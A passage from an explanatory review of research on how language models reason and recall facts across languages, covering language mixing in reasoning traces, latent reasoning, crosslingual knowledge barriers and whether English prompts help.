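These gains are often smaller than they sound. The Korean gain is 10 problems out of 311, and the Thai gain is three. With English features, the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered only 3% to 11% on school maths, and Gemma-2-9B recovered 2% to 14% on psychology questions. Adding random features did slightly better than adding the chosen ones in Vietnamese (52.3% against 51.8%), though it lowered the Korean and Thai scores. The researchers also used right and wrong answers from the benchmarks to choose the features, which may have inflated the results.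 Steering is therefore much weaker evidence of untapped ability than the training experiments are.

The idea that a model has an ability but fails to use it in another language explains least in hard mathematics. After training on 1,000 translated solutions, Barua and colleagues' model still averaged only about 21% on AIME in the nine languages, compared with 33% in English after training on the same number of English solutions. Keeping a long argument in order in Swahili may be a separate skill, so a model that knows all the mathematics involved could still lack an ability it needs.

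### Models that switch languages halfway

Some models mix languages within a single trace when they aren't constrained to one. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that QwQ-32B-Preview switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its solutions to Chinese MATH-500 problems, but only 0.6% of its solutions to English ones. Most often it inserted a short English word or phrase, such as "undefined", which is more precise than the Chinese alternatives and takes fewer tokens. It also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity". Sometimes it got stuck and switched entirely to English, often without success. An earlier model from the same family, trained without reinforcement learning on checkable answers, mixed languages in only 8.8% of the Chinese problems. This difference is consistent with such training, which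 rewards right answers in any mixture of languages.

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking every English word while the model answered in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, although only about 4% of the tokens had been in English before the block. English may help the model reason, or the block may have forced the model into wording it would not otherwise have produced, which could cause errors in any language. The same block raised accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so the model's usual switching between languages doesn't always help.

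Switching can also distort benchmark results. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in the language of the question, then checked how often they did. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, obedience collapsed between PolyMath's school problems and its exam-level ones:

| Language | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
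|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |

The scores went up even though the problems got harder. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model did better because it had switched to a language in which it reasons well, which is probably part of the explanation. But the exam problems also contain fewer words to misread, and Qwen3-4B did better on them in Swahili too, without changing its reasoning language. Either way, someone who saw only the 35.7% might mistake it for a measure of reasoning in Swahili, though the model did almost none of its reasoning in that language.

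The language of an answer doesn't show which language the model used in its reasoning trace. When told to write its trace in Arabic, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never did so at any level of difficulty, yet it nearly always gave its answer in Arabic.

### Is the trace the thinking?

All these experiments compare visible text, and a model may do some of its work without writing it down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for such hidden work in 11 languages. They had DeepSeek models write a full trace in the language of the question, kept only the first part of it, and made the model answer at once. Let a(r) be its accuracy when it sees a fraction r of the trace, and g(r) the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible part. The score for hidden, or latent, reasoning is

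∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the model sees half the trace and gets 60% of the problems right, but a quarter of those correct answers already appear in that half. That point contributes 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. A high score means the model often has the answer before writing it.

On school maths, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.52 in Spanish and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. In several high-resource languages it solved about a fifth of the problems without a reasoning trace. On AIME the score was 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili. So the trace seems partly dispensable for easy problems but not for hard ones, where its language also matters most.

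The school problems are public, so the model might have memorised the answers. To check, Liu and colleagues took problems that the model could solve without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each, which should have made the old answer wrong. In English, the model still gave the old answer to 32% of the altered problems. The old answer was still correct for about a tenth of them, so the share of memorised answers is probably lower than 32%. Memory therefore explains some of the result, but not most.

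Liu and colleagues also checked, at each layer of the model, how highly it ranked the correct number as its next word. The ranking changed from layer to layer in much the same way in every language. This is weaker evidence of a common method than it seems, because the correct answer is the same number in every language. The researchers then compared the model's internal states for problems in other languages with its states for the same problems in English. The states for German, Chinese and Russian were close to those for English, and German stayed close even when the model got the problem wrong. The states for Swahili and Telugu were further away.

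Liu and colleagues describe this as an English-centred path. The results fit that description, but they don't show that the model internally translates German into English. The model may process both languages using shared representations that belong to neither, but that English shaped most because it supplied most of the training text. Song and colleagues found something like this in Gemma-2-9B, where 25 of the 28 features they examined responded to both English and Korean. One responded to "make" and its Korean equivalent, but much more strongly to the English word. To find out whether the model depends on the English-like part of its state, researchers would have to remove that part while the model works on a German problem and see whether it still gets the answer.

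## Whether English is always the best language to ask in

If models have read more English than any other language, and handle a German problem much like an English one, asking them every question in English seems sensible. Researchers have often tested models this way, and early experiments supported the practice.

### The case for English

Translating a test into English often raises a model's score. But researchers have usually used a separate translation program, trained on huge numbers of sentences paired with their translations. If a test was translated from Swahili, for example, a higher score could mean that the model works better in English, or just that the program handles Swahili better than the model does.

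Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed the outside program. (Some of them later built Latxa.) They showed a model four sample translations, had it translate the question into English, and then had the same model answer its own translation. They called this self-translation. Apart from the four samples, the model gets no outside help, so any improvement must come from abilities it already had but didn't use when asked directly. These are the results for the largest model they tested, LLaMA 30B:

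| Test | Guessing | Asked directly | Self-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 50% | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 50% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 33% | 37.0% | 43.5% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 50% | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| School maths | 0% | 15.5% | 16.3% |

All seven models in the main comparison did better on average with self-translation, although the smallest gained only 0.3 points. Larger models mostly gained more. Using an outside translator worked even better, but its advantage over self-translation shrank with model size.

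These models were weak, and on some tests they barely beat guessing when asked directly. The tests also favour English, because people had made them by translating English originals, so self-translation put each question back into its original language. None of the tests was designed to measure local knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that English helped the models of 2023 to reason about a text they were given, but it provides little evidence about recalling facts.

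### Local facts in two languages

Eojin Kang and Juae Kim (not the Kang and Kim of the kitten problem) tested recall in a paper that has also appeared as *When Language Shapes Thought*. They collected multiple-choice questions written in Chinese (1,060), Korean (1,345) and Arabic (1,466), on subjects such as Chinese food, Korean law and Islamic studies. They left out questions about grammar and vocabulary because translation can change their meaning. Four models answered the questions in the original language and in Google's English translation, three times each. They also answered the English versions with an added instruction, such as "Think in Korean and answer in English."

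| Questions and model | Original language | English | English, told to think in the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.67% | 61.23% | 64.40% |
| Chinese: GPT-4o-mini | 57.67% | 52.80% | 53.08% |
| Chinese: Llama 3.1 70B | 63.90% | 59.09% | 60.75% |
| Chinese: Mistral Small 24B | 60.47% | 54.47% | 55.79% |
| Korean: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 78.07% | 67.63% | 69.27% |
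| Korean: GPT-4o-mini | 69.62% | 62.08% | 63.15% |
| Korean: Llama 3.1 70B | 65.53% | 62.78% | 64.49% |
| Korean: Mistral Small 24B | 63.57% | 60.25% | 60.94% |
| Arabic: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 83.76% | 77.49% | 78.24% |
| Arabic: GPT-4o-mini | 79.85% | 74.67% | 75.53% |
| Arabic: Llama 3.1 70B | 71.42% | 75.49% | 75.63% |
| Arabic: Mistral Small 24B | 61.62% | 66.48% | 69.17% |

Gemini got about 140 more of the Korean questions right in Korean than in English. English was better in only two of the twelve comparisons, for Llama and Mistral on the Arabic questions. It isn't obvious why. Meta had not trained Llama 3.1 to follow instructions in Arabic, Chinese or Korean, yet Llama did better in Chinese and Korean than in English. The subject of the questions may matter more than this training, since there is plenty of English text about Islam and probably much less about Korean local government.

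Some results for older models count even more strongly against the belief that English is always best. Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1, replied to Korean questions in English more than 99% of the time, yet it scored slightly higher when asked in Korean (64.2%) than when asked in English (61.8%). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.0% when asked the Arabic questions in Arabic and 65.0% when asked them in English, whereas its successor, GPT-4o-mini, did better on the same questions in Arabic than in English. The best language therefore depends on the model as well as on the facts.

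### What "think in Korean" changes

Telling Gemini to think in Korean raised its score on the English versions of the Korean questions from 67.63% to 69.27%, a gain of about 22 questions. The gains for other models and languages were mostly as small, averaging 1.3 points, but all twelve were positive. When the researchers asked in the original language and told the models to think in English, all twelve scores fell, by an average of 0.9 points. The comparisons share questions, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Adding "Think in English" to an English question made almost no difference, so the gains don't come merely from adding an instruction.

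Kang and Kim conclude that models do better when the language of their internal thought matches the language of the knowledge. Prompting a model to think in a given language doesn't show that, because nobody observed which language the models computed in. For example, Llama 3.1 was asked why so many people travel every day between Seoul and Gyeonggi, the province around it. It chose "because the distance is close" in all three runs when asked in English, and work and study in all three when told to think in Korean. It wrote out its reasoning in English in both cases, and the better answer didn't depend on any fact recorded only in Korean.

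The instruction to "think in Korean" may simply act as a hint that the question has something to do with Korea, which an English translation can hide. When Kang and Kim instead told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Korean speaker, it scored 63.11% on the English versions, almost the same as when told to think in Korean (63.15%). A prompt such as "This question is about Korea" would help test this, because it gives the hint without mentioning a language.

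However the instruction works, its effect is small. Gemini's scores in Korean and English differ by 10.44 points, and the instruction recovered 1.64 of them, or 16%. Translation may account for some of the rest. The English version of one Chinese question, about which of four dishes is Manchu, apparently turned a yellow braised chicken into "Huang's Steamed Chicken" and a blood sausage into blood soup. A model could know these dishes well and not recognise them under those names. When told to think in Chinese, Gemini put the Chinese names back before answering and got the question right.

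*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) offers a check on this, because it compares human and machine translations. Native speakers wrote 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages. Replacing human translations with machine translations lowered every model's average score, by between 2% and 34% of its value. But Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored 6.1 points higher on average when asked in the local language than in English, and GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, a French model, scored 5.4 points lower in the local language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point advantage in the local language is probably a marking problem, because answers had to match the expected wording exactly and chat models often strayed from the required format, especially in English. So bad translation probably inflates the gap that Kang and Kim found, but is unlikely to account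 for all of it.

### Perplexity and a small training experiment

Kang and Kim also measured how predictable Llama 3.1 found the questions, using perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

The researchers took only questions that Llama consistently got right in one language and wrong in the other. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In all three languages, the original wording had a lower perplexity than the English. They take this as a sign that the model was more familiar with the material in the original language.

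Comparing perplexities across languages is risky, because a Korean word may be split into more tokens than an English one, and the later tokens in a word are often easy to predict. To check, Kang and Kim repeated the measurement on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, using a human Korean translation and a machine translation of it back into English. This time English had the lower perplexity, 9.96 against 11.52, so the way words are split can't be the whole explanation. But the English may have been predictable to Llama because the questions were in its training data.

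A model can predict a question's wording well without being able to answer it. Llama answered 95 Arabic questions correctly only in English and 42 only in Arabic, even though the Arabic wording had the lower perplexity.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 further on 100,000 factual statements about Korean culture, in four versions:

| Training text | Questions in Korean | Questions in English |
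|---|---|---|
| None | 65.53% | 62.78% |
| Korean statements | 65.28% | 62.87% |
| The same statements translated into English | 64.26% | 64.61% |
| Korean statements with "Let's think in Korean" added | 65.97% | 64.51% |
| Korean statements with "Let's think in English" added | 65.80% | 63.07% |

Adding a short phrase to the Korean text helped with English questions about as much as translating all of it did, and it didn't lower the Korean score. But the gain over the untrained model is 1.7 points, or about 23 questions, and the untrained model's English score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.9. Kang and Kim call the experiment preliminary. Training several copies of each version would show whether the phrase matters. If it does, it would be a way to move knowledge between languages with very little work.

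### Good translators that can't use what they know

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* that models can connect two languages when the text is in front of them, as in translation, but often have trouble using facts learned in one language to answer in another. They call this a crosslingual knowledge barrier. GPT-4 translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English almost as well as Google Translate, scoring 88.7 against 89.0 on a measure designed to predict human ratings. But when the researchers mixed languages within MMLU questions, so that a question in Italian might have one option in German and another in Spanish, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

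The mixed-up exam exaggerates the barrier. Models did worst when only the correct option was in a foreign language, and better than in plain English when only one wrong option was. They evidently tend to avoid the option that looks different, which is a bad exam habit but doesn't mean that they lack the knowledge. Five worked examples in the same mixed format brought GPT-4 back up to 77.7%, which is over two thirds of the way to its original score. (Examples might have raised its score in plain English too.)

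A better test is to teach a model something new in one language and ask about it in another. Chua and colleagues trained models on English passages about Harry Potter and, separately, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The models learned, but they still did best in English. The invented authors should give the cleanest result, since no model could have read about them in French. But the researchers scored these answers by how much their wording overlapped with an English answer, so a correct reply in French would have lost marks. They chose this method because the trained models tended to reply in English whatever the language of the question.

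Training on ordinary Wikipedia text that kept switching languages helped a little. When the language changed every few words, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the mixed-up exam rose from 48.6% to 50.9%. Similar training also improved answers about Harry Potter in languages the mixture didn't include.

The barrier also affects people who ask in English about facts recorded in other languages. *Language Models’ Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a question whose answer is Saudi Arabia. Several leading models of the time answered it correctly when asked in Arabic, but not in English, Hindi or Swahili.

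### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models are better at most languages, but studies from 2026 still find that models can access some knowledge more easily in one language than in another.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) provides the most direct evidence because it controlled a model's training data. The researchers trained a model further without any Persian text about the people and things they would ask about, so any facts it could then give about them in Persian must have come largely from English. The model answered 39.9% of the questions that tested this transfer and 24.4% of a comparison set. The two sets had shown almost no difference before the extra training. Some facts therefore transferred from English to Persian, but most did not.

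Differences in script may be a large part of the problem. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, on two sets of questions about local facts. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the fact's home language, after adjusting for the model, the source of the questions and how well the model reads the language. Using the same language as well made no further measurable difference. The models nearly always reasoned in English, so the reasoning language doesn't explain the gap.

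Names cause some of the trouble, because a Korean or Serbian name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. Starting the trace with the key name in its original script raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on questions in a different script and 0.5 on the others, which is a small part of the gap. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that reading skill was the strongest predictor of recall. Each extra point on a reading test went with about one extra point of recall.

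The largest comparison is Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, which covers 79 models and 13 languages. They started from the idea that asking about Chinese customs in Chinese has two effects that can cancel out. The model may reach the relevant facts more easily, but it may also understand the question less well. To separate them, they estimated each model's ability, θ, from

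P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty of a question. Each model gets separate values of θ for general and culture-specific questions in each language. They then calculated

local gap = θ(specific, local) − θ(specific, English)

general gap = θ(general, local) − θ(general, English)

knowledge gap = local gap − general gap.

For Chinese, the average local gap was 0.48 and the general gap −0.44, so the knowledge gap was 0.92. This means a model that gets 70% right in English would get about 60% of equally difficult general questions right in Chinese, but 79% of questions about China. The general gap favoured English for every model and language shown, while the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of cases. For most languages, the two gaps roughly cancelled out or left English slightly ahead, which may be why earlier studies disagreed so much.

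Zhang and colleagues avoid some of the problems with the earlier Korean experiment. Native speakers checked the English translations and discarded the poor ones. The prompts for culture-specific questions named the country in both languages, so the local-language version had no extra hint about where the question came from.

Their subtraction can overstate the knowledge gap, though, because the questions about China were written in Chinese and translated into English, while the general questions were translated the other way. If translation always makes a question a little harder, by t on the ability scale, the local gap comes out too high by t and the general gap too low by t. Subtracting the general gap from the local gap then makes the knowledge gap too high by 2t. For translation to explain the whole Chinese result, t would have to be 0.46, enough to lower a model's accuracy from 70%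 to about 60%. Checked translations are unlikely to make questions that much harder. But models may also have seen the original questions during training, which would inflate the knowledge gap too.

The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.4, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in most cases answered questions about local culture better in the local language than in English. Their gap in general performance between the two languages was among the smallest, which made the local language's advantage in knowledge easier to see. As this gap shrinks, users have less need to ask in English, but the language of the question still matters. *CulturALL* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages was lower when researchers translated the prompts into English.

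These are no longer their companies' best models. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well on Global-MMLU in Yoruba as in English. But those questions were originally written in English, so the result doesn't show whether the model can recall Yoruba facts equally well in both languages.

### Letting the model choose

A model can try to recall a fact in a language other than the one the question is in. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of answering factual questions with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. One test used facts with Wikipedia coverage in all the languages tested, and the other used facts with an article in only one of them. The table shows the gain over answering directly, in percentage points.

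| Method | Facts covered in every language | Facts covered in one language |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the question's language first | +7 | +6 |
| Translate into English and answer there | +12 | +9 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | +16 | +15 |

On these results, English is a good default and considerably better than staying in the user's language, but it does worse than letting the model choose the language. Even for questions asked in English about widely covered facts, accuracy was 72.6% when the models reasoned in English and 75.5% when they chose a language.

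Some of the advantage may come from thinking about the fact's origin rather than from switching language. On the facts covered in one language, the models scored 51.0% when told which language that was, slightly less than the 53.1% they reached by working it out themselves. But on the widely covered facts, models that chose a language without being told to consider the origin did just as well, and about 4 points better than when they went through English.

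### A sum and a Manchu dish

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, looked at reasoning and recall separately. They trained small models in English on short multiple-choice puzzles that contain everything needed to solve them, including sums and deductions about invented things ("Everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta"). They then gave the models the same puzzles in nine other languages. If s is the share of the puzzles solved in English that the model also solves in the other language, and g is the chance of guessing right, then

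transfer = (s − g) / (1 − g).

With four options and s = 0.94, transfer is 0.69 / 0.75 = 92%. Transfer often exceeded 90% in seven of the nine languages. On yes-or-no questions that depend on outside facts, it was clearly higher when the researchers supplied the facts than when the model had to recall them.

Reasoning doesn't always carry over this well. The puzzles were short, and the models that Barua and colleagues tested were much less accurate when they wrote long competition solutions outside English. *XLGoBench* (2026) reports that in every language, newer models solve easy algorithmic puzzles and fail at very hard ones. Gaps between languages appear on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and which puzzles show them varies by model.

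A Chinese speaker might ask how much change Li gets from a 50-yuan note after buying three plates of dumplings at 14 yuan each, and then ask which of four dishes is Manchu. The first question contains every fact needed to calculate the answer (50 − 3 × 14 = 8), and a decent translation keeps them all. The second gives only the names of the dishes, so a model can't work out the answer unless it connects those names with what it has read.

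To be right, the model has to read the question correctly and then find the answer:

P(right) = P(reads it correctly) × P(finds the answer | reads it correctly).

Suppose a model reads English slightly better than Chinese, does sums equally well in both, and recalls Chinese food better when asked in Chinese. These numbers are invented:

| Question | Reads it correctly | Finds the answer | Right |
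|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, in English | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Sum, in Chinese | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Dish, in English | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Dish, in Chinese | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The speaker should use English to ask about the change and Chinese to ask about the dish. But if the model reads only 70% of Chinese questions correctly, the chance of a right answer to the dish question in Chinese drops to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53, and English becomes the better choice for both. A similar difference in reading ability may be why GPT-3.5 did much better on the Arabic questions in English, while GPT-4o-mini did better in Arabic.
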